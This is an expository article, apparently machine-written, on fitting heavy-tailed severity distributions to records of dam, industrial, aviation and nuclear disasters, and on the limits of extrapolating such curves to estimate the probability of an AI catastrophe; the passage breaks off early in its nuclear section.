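# Heavy-tailed severity of technological disasters and what it implies for the probability of an AI catastrophe

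## How the severity of disasters is measured and fitted

Technological disasters are accidents in systems that people built and run, such as dam failures, explosions at chemical plants, reactor accidents, shipwrecks and air crashes. Most are small, but a few are so large that they account for much of the total harm on record. Statisticians call a distribution with this property heavy-tailed. When researchers plot how often accidents reach each size, the points often fall along a fairly smooth curve. This raises the question of whether the curve can be extended to sizes that no accident has yet reached.

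Insurers have to assume that a curve fitted to past accidents still holds slightly beyond the worst of them. In *Modeling catastrophic deaths using EVT with a microsimulation approach to reinsurance pricing*, Leppisaari (2013) fitted a curve to the death tolls of accidents that killed more than three people in Finland or Sweden between 1910 and 2009, to estimate the probability of accidents worse than any in the data. Life insurance covers death from almost any cause, so there was no single physical process to model, and Leppisaari modeled the number of deaths without modeling their causes. Some writers on catastrophic risk have also extrapolated from death tolls without modeling causes, but much further, to events that would kill much of humanity, and a few have applied this method to artificial intelligence (AI).

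### Frequency and severity

The size of a disaster is usually measured in deaths, money, or a physical quantity such as the radiation released, and the choice can change how disasters rank. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, plots wars by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries that fought. On that scale the worst war between 1816 and 1980 is the one between Paraguay and Bolivia in the 1930s, at 382, compared with 142 for the First World War and 106 for the Second. The choice can also change how heavy the tail is. Jo and Ko (2018), in *Large Variance and Fat Tail of Damage by Natural Disaster*, found that damage in dollars from tornadoes in the United States had a much heavier tail than casualties did. Some databases combine deaths and costs. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, added $6 million per death to the other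 costs of each nuclear accident.

The accident rate, λ, is the number of accidents a year, regardless of their severity. The severity distribution gives the probabilities of different sizes of harm, given that an accident has occurred. It is most conveniently written as an exceedance probability, P(X ≥ x), the probability that an accident's severity X is at least x. If 5 of 100 recorded accidents killed 50 people or more, the observed exceedance probability at 50 deaths is 5%.

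Suppose that accidents happen independently of one another and at a steady rate, so that the number in a year follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ. The number of accidents of size x or more then follows a Poisson distribution too, with mean λ·P(X ≥ x). The chance of a year without any is exp(−λ·P(X ≥ x)), which leaves

annual probability of at least one accident of size x or more = 1 − exp(−λ·P(X ≥ x)).

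When the product λ·P(X ≥ x) is small, the annual probability is almost equal to it. For a period of several years, one multiplies the exponent by the number of years. Wheatley and colleagues forecast nuclear accidents in this way, with λ equal to the rate per reactor times the number of reactors. (Their equation as printed gives the chance of no such accident, so the reader has to subtract it from one.)

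Terrorism is a well-documented example, although it is not a technological disaster. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2012) used a database of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, about 330 a year. They removed the attack on New York of September 11, 2001, which killed 2,749 people by their count, and estimated from the rest how likely an attack of at least that size had been. One of their fitted curves gave a probability of 0.000027 that any given deadly attack would be that large. Multiplying this by the number of attacks per year gives λ·P(X ≥ x) of about 0.009, which means a chance of a little under 1% in any one year and 30% over the forty years.

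### Power laws and their rivals

A power law, or Pareto distribution, is a severity distribution in which

P(X ≥ x) = (x/u)^(−α) for every x above a threshold u.

The exponent α is the tail index, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. At every point on the curve, multiplying the size by ten divides the exceedance probability by 10^α. With α = 1, accidents that kill at least 1,000 people are a tenth as common as accidents that kill at least 100, and those that kill at least 10,000 are a hundredth as common.

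A hypothetical record of ten accidents above a threshold of 10 deaths illustrates the effect on the total. Each accident has the size that a power law assigns to its rank, so the worst has an exceedance probability of 1/10, the second worst 2/10, and so on.

| Tail index α | Deaths in the ten accidents | Total | Share of the largest | Share of the largest among 1,000 accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
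| 0.5 | 1,000; 250; 111; 63; 40; 28; 20; 16; 12; 10 | 1,550 | 65% | 61% |
| 1 | 100; 50; 33; 25; 20; 17; 14; 13; 11; 10 | 293 | 34% | 13% |
| 2 | 32; 22; 18; 16; 14; 13; 12; 11; 11; 10 | 159 | 20% | 2% |

The final column shows the same calculation for a record a hundred times as long. In the longer record, the worst accident's share of the total becomes very small at α = 2 but barely falls at α = 0.5, where the worst accident grows about as fast as the total. The largest of n accidents above a threshold u typically has a size of about u·n^(1/α). Newman derives this rate of growth for power laws in general. For 1,000 accidents above 10 deaths, the largest would typically kill about 320 people at α = 2, 10,000 at α = 1 and 10 million at α = 0.5, though real samples scatter widely around these figures. For tail indices below 1, Wheatley and colleagues give a rule of thumb that the largest event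 accounts for roughly 1 − α of the total.

When α is 1 or below, the mean is infinite. Any real record still has a finite average, but Newman explains that this average swings enormously from one record to the next, so the average of past accidents is no guide to the average of future ones. When α is above 1, the mean is finite, but accidents that pass a given level can still be many times that level on average. Charpentier and Flachaire (2019), in *Pareto models for risk management*, give the average size of events beyond any level x as α/(α − 1) times x, which is twice x at α = 2 and eleven times x at α = 1.1.

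Readers who compare papers need to check which exponent each one prints. Economists and actuaries usually report the tail index. Physicists usually report the density exponent, which describes the probability density (the height of the curve at x) and not the probability of x or more. The density is the slope of the exceedance probability with its sign reversed, and taking the slope of a power raises the exponent by one, so

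density exponent = α + 1.

Papers often use the letter α for either the density exponent or the tail index, which is smaller by one. Clauset and Woodard report a density exponent of 2.4 for terrorist attacks, which corresponds to a tail index of 1.4. Jo and Ko report density exponents of about 2 for tornado casualties and 1.5 for property damage, which correspond to tail indices of about 1 and 0.5. Wheatley and colleagues report 0.55 for the cost of nuclear accidents, which is already a tail index. Anyone who mistook 2.4 for the tail index would conclude that attacks ten times larger are 250 times rarer, whereas the fitted curve makes them 25 times rarer.

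The usual alternative to the power law is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the size is normally distributed. Its exceedance probability is 1 − Φ((ln x − μ)/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of ln x. Lognormal sizes can also span many orders of magnitude, and over a limited range the distribution can look just like a power law, but its exceedance probability eventually falls faster than that of any power law.

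The generalized Pareto distribution covers more cases with one formula. For accidents above a threshold u,

P(X ≥ x, given X ≥ u) = (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and ξ is the shape parameter. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and has tail index 1/ξ; the pure power law is the special case β = ξu. If ξ is zero, the formula turns into an exponential decline. If ξ is negative, the distribution stops dead at u + β/|ξ|, so the severity has an upper limit. A theorem from the 1970s by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan gives this family its standing. For a very wide class of distributions, whatever lies above a high enough threshold comes close to a generalized Pareto distribution.

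That theorem is the best theoretical justification for extending a tail beyond the data, but it holds only in the limit and doesn't specify how high the threshold must be for a given record. The lognormal has ξ = 0 in the limit, yet at the thresholds a real record allows, it can easily be mistaken for a distribution with positive ξ. Researchers also sometimes decide the sign of ξ in advance. *Robust Estimation of Operational Risk* (2010) considers only positive values of ξ for the losses it models, on the grounds that the distribution would otherwise have an upper bound.

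### Fitting the curve step by step

The standard method for fitting a power law comes from Clauset, Shalizi and Newman's *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007, published in *SIAM Review* in 2009). They use the density exponent, but the text below uses the tail index.

Fitting begins by choosing a threshold above which to fit the power law, because real data seldom follow one from the smallest event upward. Charpentier and Flachaire note that distributions are Pareto in practice only very far up, say in the top tenth of a percent. A threshold that is too low biases the estimate by including events that do not follow the power law, while one that is too high discards useful data. Clauset and colleagues fit a power law above each candidate threshold and keep the threshold with the smallest Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest vertical gap between the fitted and observed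 curves. In their deliberately difficult test, the method needed about 1,000 events above the threshold to recover the true value well, more than most disaster records contain.

Next comes the tail index. With n accidents of sizes x_1 to x_n above u, the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the value under which the observed data would have been most probable, is

α = n / Σ ln(x_i/u).

The density at x is (α/u)(x/u)^(−α−1), so the logarithm of the probability of the whole record is n ln α − (α + 1) Σ ln(x_i/u), plus terms without α. Setting its derivative with respect to α to zero gives n/α = Σ ln(x_i/u), so the average logarithm of x/u estimates 1/α. For counts such as deaths, Clauset and colleagues replace u with u − ½, an approximation accurate to about 1% when the threshold is 6 or more.

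The standard error of the estimate is about α/√n. In the middle row of the invented record, where the true tail index is 1, the logarithms add up to 7.9, so the estimate is 10/7.9 = 1.26 and the standard error is 0.40. That is a respectable result for ten accidents, and the error has little effect on probabilities near the data, but it has a large effect far from them. At a million deaths, 100,000 times the threshold, a tail index one standard error below the estimate gives an exceedance probability of 1 in 20,000, and one standard error above gives 1 in 200 million. Clauset and colleagues suggest 50 events as a rough minimum for a reliable estimate. Even then, the formula covers only sampling error, not errors in the threshold or in the choice of a power law.

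Clauset and Woodard show how much uncertainty the threshold can add. They resampled the terrorism data 10,000 times and refitted the curve each time. With the threshold fixed at 10 deaths, 90% of the resulting probabilities for an attack on the scale of September 11 lay between 20% and 41%. When they estimated the threshold separately for each refit, the interval widened to between 18% and 67%, because some refits had thresholds of 4 or 5 deaths and heavier tails.

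The formula returns a tail index for any set of numbers, so a fitted index doesn't show that the data follow a power law. Clauset and colleagues test the goodness of fit by simulation. They generate thousands of artificial records from the fitted power law, fit a new power law to each, and measure how far each record lies from its own fit. The p-value is the fraction of artificial records that lie further from their fit than the real record does from its own. They reject the power law when p is 0.1 or less, but a higher p-value is only mild support for it. In their trials with samples of about 100 events or fewer, data from a lognormal and even an exponential distribution typically passed as well. The nuclear record that Wheatley and colleagues analyze is in this range, with 59 accidents above the threshold since 1980.

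The last step is to fit alternative distributions and compare them with the power law. The comparison uses each distribution's likelihood, which is the probability it gives to the observed data. The sign of the logarithm of the ratio between two likelihoods shows which distribution fits better, and a further test checks whether chance alone could have produced that sign. If it could, the data can't distinguish between the two distributions. This happened often when Clauset and colleagues applied the whole procedure to 24 data sets that earlier authors had described as power laws, including wars, blackouts, wildfires and terrorist attacks. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test in 17 of them, but the frequency of words in English text was the only case where it fit well and every alternative fit badly. The comparison ruled out the lognormal in only one of the 24.

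### Why a straight line proves little

Much of the older literature skipped these steps. Taking logarithms of the power law gives ln P(X ≥ x) = −α ln(x/u), a straight line with slope −α, so researchers plotted their data on logarithmic axes and measured the slope of the line they saw. This method estimates the exponent poorly. Newman drew a million random numbers from a power law with a density exponent of 2.5, and an ordinary least-squares line through the histogram gave 2.26 ± 0.02, which is off by twelve times the stated error. Maximum likelihood on the same numbers gave 2.500 ± 0.002. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also warns that such graphical fits "can be grossly erroneous".

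The line is even weaker as evidence for a power law. Clauset and colleagues plotted three samples of 100 values, one from a power law, one from a lognormal and one from an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight. A power law must look straight on logarithmic axes, but many other distributions also do over a short range. The density of a lognormal is a parabola on these axes, and it bends slowly when σ is large. For the lognormal in their example (μ = 0.3, σ = 2), the local density exponent is 1.6 at a size of 15, 2.8 at 1,500 and 4.5 at 1.5 million. Someone with data from only the first part of that range sees a gentle slope with a bit of noise at the end, where there are few points. A high r², the share of variation that the line accounts for, doesn't settle the question either, because distributions that are not power laws can also produce one.

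Within the range of the data, the choice of curve can matter little, and an engineer estimating the frequency of middling accidents can use whichever fits. Clauset and colleagues note that two curves that cannot be told apart on the data may still imply enormously different probabilities for events far beyond that range. For terrorism, Clauset and Woodard put the probability of an attack on the scale of September 11 at 30% with the power law and a fixed threshold, 19% with a stretched exponential (a curve that declines more slowly than a plain exponential) and 11% with the lognormal. The data could not rule out any of the three. The estimates differ by nearly a factor of three, even though the attack was less than six times as large as the next largest, which killed about 500 people.

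### From the curve to a probability for AI

Given a rate, a threshold and a tail index, the annual-probability formula gives a number for an event of any size, including one that kills 800 million people, roughly a tenth of humanity. This is the point at which an event becomes a civilization-scale catastrophe. An argument that uses the disaster record to estimate the probability of such a catastrophe from AI needs four premises.

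1. The severity of past technological disasters has a power-law tail.
2. That tail continues to civilization scale.
3. AI accidents come from the same severity distribution, or from one like it.
4. The rate of accidents and the tail stay as they were.

The fitting procedure can directly test only the first claim, and the usual result is that a power law is plausible but so is at least one other distribution. The second claim concerns sizes for which the accident record has no data, and where severity may reach an upper limit. The true curve may drop below the power law there, or the largest events may come from a separate mechanism and lie above it. The third claim is a judgment about the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the frequency of a new kind of event, and choosing thresholds more carefully cannot settle it.

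The fourth premise is that accidents are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, which both the Poisson formula and the maximum-likelihood estimate assume. Paddock (2013), in *Editorial*, recorded that discussants questioned this assumption when the journal opened the terrorism paper to discussion. Clauset and Woodard themselves call it foolish to believe the assumption in any very strong sense, though they found it statistically defensible for the whole world over several decades. Extreme value theory offers little help when the assumption fails. Leppisaari notes that for processes that change over time, the general theory allows too many limiting distributions to single out a model, so the analyst has to specify how the process changes. Wheatley and colleagues found such changes in nuclear power, where accidents per reactor became less frequent after the 1970s, while the tail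 of their costs grew heavier after about 1980.

Even with the severity curve held fixed, the forecast depends heavily on how often events occur. Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 in the decade from 2012 under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks a year. With the power law, the estimate was 12% at 400 attacks a year, 46% at 2,000 and 94% at 10,000.

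## Death tolls from dams, industry and transport

Deaths are the easiest measure for testing whether the severity of past technological disasters has a power-law tail, because nearly every accident record includes them. Researchers have fitted severity curves to several such records outside the nuclear industry. They disagree about which curve fits best, partly because the disasters and the records differ.

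### The international disaster database

The broadest record is EM-DAT, the international disaster database run by UCLouvain in Belgium. Under its *Entry Criteria*, a disaster qualifies if it kills at least 10 people, affects at least 100, or leads to an emergency declaration or a call for international assistance.

Chatterjee and Chakrabarti (2016), in *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters*, fitted power laws to the database's death tolls for 1900 to 2013. For the 1,062 "miscellaneous accidents", which killed 62,822 people, they found a density exponent of 1.81 ± 0.12 above 100 deaths. For all 16,295 disasters, they found 1.48 ± 0.03 above 5,000 deaths. The corresponding tail indices are 0.81 and 0.48, which means that events ten times as deadly are 6.5 times rarer among miscellaneous accidents and three times rarer among all disasters. Both indices are below 1,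 so neither fitted curve has a finite mean if it has no upper limit, although the index for accidents is less than two standard errors below 1.

Neither result is specifically about industry or transport. EM-DAT's *Complex and Technological Hazards* defines a miscellaneous accident as a technological accident that is neither industrial nor a transport accident, such as a fire, explosion or collapse involving houses. The fit for this category therefore leaves out factories, ships and aircraft. The fit for all disasters includes them, but also earthquakes, droughts, floods and epidemics, which account for most of the deadliest entries. The average disaster in the full record killed about 2,400 people, compared with 59 for the average miscellaneous accident, and the deadliest entry is the 1931 flood in China, with 3.7 million deaths. The database has also changed since Chatterjee and Chakrabarti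 downloaded it in 2014. In 2023 its managers removed "complex disasters", meaning major famines for which drought was not the main cause.

Chatterjee and Chakrabarti estimated the exponents by maximum likelihood but didn't test the goodness of fit or compare the power law with a lognormal or any other distribution. At least one of their error margins is also too small to be a standard error. They give 1.51 ± 0.01 for wildfires, but the usual formula, α/√n, yields at least 0.04 even if n includes all 146 fires in the record, and they used only fires with more than 50 deaths. If the margin for miscellaneous accidents follows the formula, only about 45 of the 1,062 accidents were above the threshold. With so few events, lognormal data would probably have been mistaken for a power law.

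### Dams

When a dam fails, the number of deaths depends on how much water it held, who lives downstream and how much warning they get. *Life Safety Consequences of Dam Failures in the U.S.*, from Stanford University's National Performance of Dams Program, lists 63 fatal failures in the United States between 1850 and 2016, excluding tailings dams, which hold mining waste. These failures killed between 3,432 and 3,736 people in total, with individual tolls ranging from 1 to 2,209. The deadliest, which caused the 1889 flood at Johnstown, Pennsylvania, accounts for about 60% of the deaths. The other 62 killed an average of 20 to 25 people each.

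Wheatley and colleagues' rule of thumb, that the largest event's share is roughly 1 − α, would suggest a tail index (α) of about 0.4 here. But that estimate depends almost entirely on the Johnstown flood, and it would have been much higher if most people there had left in time.

About 4% of dam failures in the United States killed anyone. The probability that an accident kills at least one person is therefore about 4% if "accident" means any failure and 100% if it means a fatal one. Combining the rate of all failures with the severity distribution of fatal failures would overestimate deaths by a factor of about 25.

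Kalinina, Spada and Burgherr (2020), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Dam Accidents Worldwide*, studied accidents between 1911 and 2016. They classified them by what the dam was for and by whether the country belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Many of the resulting groups contain few accidents, so they used a Bayesian hierarchical model. Each group has its own frequency and severity parameters, but the model treats these as draws from a common distribution and estimates both levels together. In the simplest model of this type, the estimate for a group is

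w × (the group's own average) + (1 − w) × (the overall average), with w = n/(n + k),

where n is the number of accidents in the group and k is the variance within groups divided by the variance between them. If k is 10, a group with 90 accidents gets 90% of its estimate from its own data, while a group with 5 gets only a third.

For every dam purpose, accidents were more frequent and their maximum consequences were larger outside the OECD. Multipurpose dams had more frequent accidents and larger maximum consequences than single-purpose dams. Accidents became less frequent over time for almost all purposes, which is evidence against a constant rate. The method makes good use of scarce data by estimating a small group's severity curve largely from the other groups. This makes the curves somewhat alike whether or not the dams share a tail, so the method is less useful for testing whether they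 do. Even with data from other groups, estimates of the largest tolls can remain very uncertain. In *Application of a Bayesian hierarchical modeling for risk assessment of accidents* (2018), the same team's earlier study of hydropower dams, the consequences of arch dam accidents were so uncertain that there was no statistical difference in risk between OECD countries and the rest.

Kalinina and colleagues exclude China from their non-OECD group, which is a large omission. *Using the DEMATEL-VIKOR Method in Dam Failure Path Identification* counts 3,520 dam failures there between 1954 and 2016, most of them before 1980. They include the deadliest dam disaster on record, in August 1975, when the Banqiao dam in Henan province and dozens of others failed after extreme rain from a typhoon. The lowest estimate of the death toll is about 26,000, which counts only people who drowned. Estimates that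 include later deaths from famine and disease reach 171,000, and the highest are around 230,000.

The choice among these numbers can change the ranking of industries. *Critically assessing and projecting the frequency, severity, and cost* covers 4,450 energy accidents between 1800 and 2018, which killed more than 278,000 people, and attributes 67% of the deaths, about 186,000, to hydroelectric dams. If 171,000 of those deaths are from Banqiao, replacing that figure with the lower toll of 26,000 would reduce the dams' share to 31%.

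Adding Banqiao affects a fitted power law differently. An invented record of 50 dam failures above a threshold of 100 deaths can illustrate this. The failures have the sizes that a power law with α = 1 assigns to each rank (5,000, 2,500, 1,667 and so on), and Banqiao is added as the 51st.

| Toll assigned to Banqiao | Fitted tail index | Mean deaths per failure | Chance of at least one toll this large in 51 failures, using the curve fitted to the other 50 |
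|---|---|---|---|
| (left out) | 1.06 | 450 | |
| 26,000 | 0.97 | 950 | 13% |
| 171,000 | 0.93 | 3,800 | 1.9% |
| 230,000 | 0.93 | 4,950 | 1.4% |

Maximum likelihood uses the logarithm of each size, so the tail index changes by only 0.04 between the lowest and highest tolls, well within the standard error of 0.13. The mean, however, grows fivefold. The final column matters most for the power law itself. Banqiao would be unsurprising under the same power law as the other failures if it killed 26,000 people, but it looks like an outlier if it killed 230,000.

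### Energy and chemical accidents

The Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI) in Switzerland runs the main database of accidents in the energy industry. It covers accidents since 1970 at every stage, from exploration and mining to waste disposal. According to PSI's *ENergy-related Severe Accident Database (ENSAD)*, an accident is severe if it has at least one of these consequences:

- 5 or more deaths
- 10 or more injuries
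- 200 or more evacuees
- an extensive ban on eating local food
- a release of more than 10,000 tonnes of hydrocarbons
- an enforced cleanup of at least 25 square kilometers
- an economic loss of at least $5 million in 2000 prices

An accident can therefore count as severe without killing anyone, and studies of death tolls use only the accidents that killed at least five people. The database has 4,067 of these between 1970 and 2016, out of about 23,500 records of all kinds.

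Unlike Chatterjee and Chakrabarti, Spada and Burgherr (2020) compared rival distributions in *Comparative Risk Assessment for Fossil Energy Chains Using Bayesian Model Averaging*. They divided coal, oil and gas accidents with at least five deaths into 12 groups by fuel, region and, for Chinese coal, period. They fitted six distributions to each group and scored them with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. They then weighted each distribution in proportion to exp(−BIC/2). The weight of the generalized Pareto distribution, which includes the power law as a special case, rounded to 0.00 in all 12 groups. For the 494 oil accidents outside the OECD, its BIC was 25 points worse than the best distribution's, so its weight was about 270,000 times smaller.

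The best distribution was the inverse Gaussian in ten groups and the lognormal in the other two. For large x, the density of an inverse Gaussian is proportional to

x^(−3/2) · exp(−λx/(2μ²)),

where μ is the mean and λ is a shape parameter. When λ is small compared with μ, there is a middle range in which the first factor dominates, and the curve resembles a power law with a tail index of 0.5. Further out the exponential takes over and the probability collapses. Spada and Burgherr think the inverse Gaussian suits extreme values better than the lognormal does, because its failure rate levels off while the lognormal's falls to zero. In the far tail the reverse is true. A constant failure rate means an exponential decline, and a falling one means a heavier tail.

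This is the strongest result against a power law in these records, but it isn't conclusive. The comparison uses every accident with at least five deaths, so the many small accidents largely determine the scores, and a power law might still hold for the few largest. The result also depends on where each curve starts. A heavy-tailed generalized Pareto distribution has its highest density at its lower end. If that end is at zero, the curve predicts many accidents with one to four deaths, which the data exclude by definition. An inverse Gaussian or lognormal curve can instead start near zero density and peak above five deaths.

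*Size–Frequency Distribution Characteristic of Fatalities Due to Workplace Accidents and Industry Dependency* (2025) examines about a decade of fatal accidents in four Chinese industries and describes the death tolls in each as a power law. Its exponents are for the number of accidents above each size, so they are already tail indices: 1.55 for coal mining, 2.15 for transport, 2.16 for hazardous chemicals and 2.92 for construction. The choice of a power law over the lognormal and two other distributions was based on the points looking straight on logarithmic axes, which is weak evidence. Spada and Burgherr, who compared likelihoods, instead favored the lognormal for Chinese coal in both 1994–1999 and 2009–2016.

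The differences among the four industries are more informative than the claim that each follows a power law. Construction accidents are mostly falls and falling objects, which usually kill one person, while a gas explosion in a mine can kill everyone nearby. The tail index seems to reflect how many people a single failure can kill. If so, the tail of a record that combines several industries will depend on the mix. If each industry does follow its own power law, the one with the lowest index would account for nearly all accidents above a high enough death toll.

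One popular explanation for heavy tails is that accidents grow through chain reactions. Mignan, Spada and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics of severe accidents in the oil & gas energy sector*, studied such chains in 1,187 severe accidents from ENSAD, 674 of them at refineries, 263 on tankers in the Mediterranean and 250 in gas networks. They sorted the steps of each accident into 27 types, such as human error, rupture, explosion and fire, and calculated a matrix A of the probabilities that each type leads directly to each other type. The entries of A² give the probabilities of one type leading to another in two steps, those of A³ in three, and the sum A + A² + A³ + … covers chains of every length.

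Fire and explosion often triggered each other, so accidents can escalate. However, chains of more than five events contributed very little, since the sum hardly changed after the fourth power. An unlimited cascade might produce a power law, but Mignan and colleagues did not fit a severity distribution, and longer chains don't necessarily mean more deaths. In 1991, for example, the tanker *Haven* caught fire off Genoa with 144,000 tons of crude oil aboard, exploded, broke into three parts and sank, and six people died. The data contain only severe accidents, so sinkings without a spill are mostly missing, which pushes the estimated probability that a sinking tanker spills its cargo above 90%.

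The extreme case among chemical accidents is Bhopal, India, where a pesticide plant released a cloud of methyl isocyanate in December 1984. Trujillo (2016), in *Industrial Accidents*, gives a toll of 3,787 and notes that some sources report as many as 20,000, including deaths in later years. To test whether the accident was predictable from smaller ones, Trujillo fitted a curve to 85 industrial accidents from 1917 to 2011 with at least 20 deaths each. The density exponent was 1.931, which is a tail index of 0.93. When Trujillo removed the ten deadliest accidents and refitted the curve to the other 75, it still predicted the ten well.

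This is better evidence than a good fit alone, because it tests the curve on accidents larger than those used to fit it. But Trujillo judged the agreement from a graph and tried no other distribution. The full curve did pass a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, though this is weak evidence with only 85 events.

Trujillo extended the curve beyond Bhopal and concluded that one in every thousand accidents of this kind would kill 30,000 people or more. These accidents happen roughly once a year, so one that deadly would be expected about once in a thousand years. Shifting the exponent by its stated standard error of 0.19 changes the toll of the one-in-a-thousand accident to about 9,000 or 230,000, depending on the direction. The disputed toll of Bhopal matters less to this estimate. Using 20,000 deaths instead of 3,787 would lower the tail index only from 0.93 to 0.91, although it would raise the mean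 from 147 deaths to about 340.

Trujillo thinks the curve can change. Keeping housing away from dangerous plants, for example, would reduce the largest possible tolls and make the tail lighter. The worldwide record does not meet a standard that engineers often use, under which an accident ten times as severe must be at least ten times rarer (a tail index of 1 or more). Risk assessments for individual plants nearly always meet it, so Trujillo suspects that the assessments leave something out.

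### Aircraft and their seats

Air crashes show how a power law can appear without a complicated mechanism. *Heavy-Tailed Distributions in Fatal Traffic Accidents* (Tseng, Lee and Li, 2009) plotted the number of deaths in plane accidents between 1978 and 2007. Between 5 and 200 deaths, the frequencies looked like a power law with a density exponent of 1.4 to 1.6 (a tail index of 0.4 to 0.6). A lognormal fitted less well. Above 200 deaths, the curve dropped quickly.

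Their explanation assumes that every plane is equally likely to have an accident and that the number of deaths is equally likely to be anything from 1 to the plane's capacity. The second assumption roughly matches what they saw for individual makes of aircraft, except for an excess of very low tolls that may come from cargo and training flights. So the deaths on any single type of aircraft are not heavy-tailed, and the apparent power law comes from mixing small and large aircraft.

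Suppose that there are 125 accidents, of which 100 involve planes with 20 seats, 20 involve planes with 100 seats and 5 involve planes with 400, and that every toll from 1 to the number of seats is equally likely. A toll of exactly 10 is possible on any of the planes, so the expected number of such accidents is 100/20 + 20/100 + 5/400, or about 5.2. The expected number is 0.21 for a toll of exactly 50, which is possible only on planes with 100 or 400 seats, and 0.0125 for a toll of exactly 200, which is possible only on those with 400. No accident can kill more than 400 people. With many different capacities, the expected number falls smoothly as the toll rises, rather than in a few large steps.

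The general case is just as simple. Let the density of accidents involving a plane of capacity N be proportional to N^(−b), up to a largest capacity M. An accident with x deaths needs a plane with at least x seats, and each plane of capacity N has a probability of 1/N of producing that toll, so

density at x ∝ ∫ₓᴹ N^(−b) · (1/N) dN = (x^(−b) − M^(−b))/b.

When x is far below M, the second term is negligible and the density is a power law with exponent b. As x approaches M, the second term cancels the first. If b = 1.5 and the largest plane has 500 seats, the second term reduces the density by 9% at 100 deaths, 35% at 250, 72% at 400 and 100% at 500.

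Tseng and colleagues checked this with the actual capacities of aircraft in service. For 1978 to 1987, their simulation gave an exponent of about 1.2. It rose to 1.3 when they assumed three domestic flights for every international one, since domestic flights use smaller planes. That is still a little below the observed range, so the model is incomplete, but it does explain why the observed exponent fell over the three decades as airlines added larger aircraft.

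Extrapolating from the data below 200 deaths could easily overstate the risk of deadlier accidents. If the power law continued above 200 deaths with a tail index of 0.5, one in ten of the accidents with at least five deaths would kill 500 people or more, and one in thirty would kill 5,000 or more. The deadliest accident of the period, the crash of Japan Air Lines flight 123 in 1985, killed 520.

A plane's capacity limits only the number of deaths aboard that plane. In 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. On September 11, 2001, hijackers killed far more people in the buildings they struck than the planes could have carried. Capacity limits deaths on ships less strictly because ships can be overcrowded. The ferry *Doña Paz* sank in the Philippines in 1987, killing more than 4,000 people, although its license allowed about 1,500 passengers.

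Tseng and colleagues also examined the timing of accidents, which matters for the Poisson formula. The gaps between plane accidents followed an exponential distribution with an average of about five days, as expected if accidents are independent and the rate is steady. The gaps between fatal car accidents in the United States had a heavier tail, but only because there are fewer cars on the road at night. A model in which the rate rises and falls over 24 hours reproduced the pattern, so here too a mixture of simple processes explains the heavier tail.

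### Comparing the records

| Dataset | Number of events | Threshold (deaths) | Tail index | Largest event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EM-DAT miscellaneous accidents, 1900–2013 (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | 1,062, of which perhaps 45 above the threshold | 100 | 0.81 ± 0.12 | not reported |
| EM-DAT, all disasters, 1900–2013 (Chatterjee and Chakrabarti) | 16,295 | 5,000 | 0.48 ± 0.03 | floods in China, 1931: 3.7 million |
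| Fatal dam failures in the United States, 1850–2016 (NPDP) | 63 | 1 | no fit | Johnstown, 1889: 2,209 |
| ENSAD coal, oil and gas accidents, 1970–2016 (Spada and Burgherr) | 41 to 1,182 in each of 12 groups | 5 | none, as other distributions fit better | varies by group |
| Industrial accidents, 1917–2011 (Trujillo) | 85 | 20 | 0.93 ± 0.19 | Bhopal, 1984: 3,787 to 20,000 |
| Plane accidents, 1978–2007 (Tseng and colleagues) | about 2,100, from the average gap | 5 (fit ends at 200) | 0.4 to 0.6 | Japan Air Lines 123, 1985: 520 |

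All the tail indices in the table are below 1, but they do not independently confirm a single law. The index for planes mostly reflects the sizes of aircraft, and the one for all disasters mostly reflects natural hazards. For the remaining two categories, miscellaneous accidents and industrial accidents, none of these studies compared the power law with a lognormal. Where Spada and Burgherr made that comparison, the lognormal fit better.

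A tail can also look heavier than it is when a database misses small accidents. EM-DAT's *Specific Biases* acknowledges that disasters close to the entry criteria are more likely to be missing than large ones, which attract more press coverage. A higher threshold reduces this bias.

Trujillo's data show how much this can matter. The list of industrial accidents includes those with at least 25 deaths, or with enough people injured, evacuated or left without water, but the power law starts at 20 deaths. Accidents with 20 to 24 deaths are therefore included only if they met one of the other conditions. In the worst case, the list has none of these accidents, so the correct threshold is 25 and the tail index becomes 1/(1/0.931 − ln(25/20)) = 1.17. The mean is then finite, and the one-in-a-thousand accident kills about 9,000 people instead of 30,000. The true tail index is probably between 0.931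 and 1.17.

Errors in the largest tolls are harder to correct, partly because sources differ on which deaths to count. The high figures for Banqiao and Bhopal include people who died later of disease, hunger or the effects of the gas. Researchers are much more likely to estimate such deaths for a famous catastrophe than for an accident that killed 30 people. A record that uses the high figures for its worst events and immediate deaths for the others inflates the largest tolls relative to the rest. A consistent record would either count only immediate deaths or estimate later deaths for every accident, which is rarely possible for small accidents decades ago.

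## Nuclear accident records and the tail of their costs

Death tolls are a poor measure of nuclear accidents, because few kill anyone immediately and later deaths from cancer are hard to count. Most researchers who fit severity curves to nuclear accidents use costs instead. Three accidents led the industry to change its rules: the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine in 1986, and the meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan after the tsunami of 2011. The nuclear record is therefore a good test of the fourth premise, that the accident rate and the tail do not change over time.

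### From 99 accidents to 1,250 events

The early studies used a list of nuclear accidents that the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool compiled from archives, newspapers and press wires. It includes accidents that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2018, first released in 2013) analyzed 99 of these accidents. *Statistical Review of Nuclear Power Accidents* (Hofert and Wüthrich, 2013) covered 102, of which 61 cost more than $20 million.

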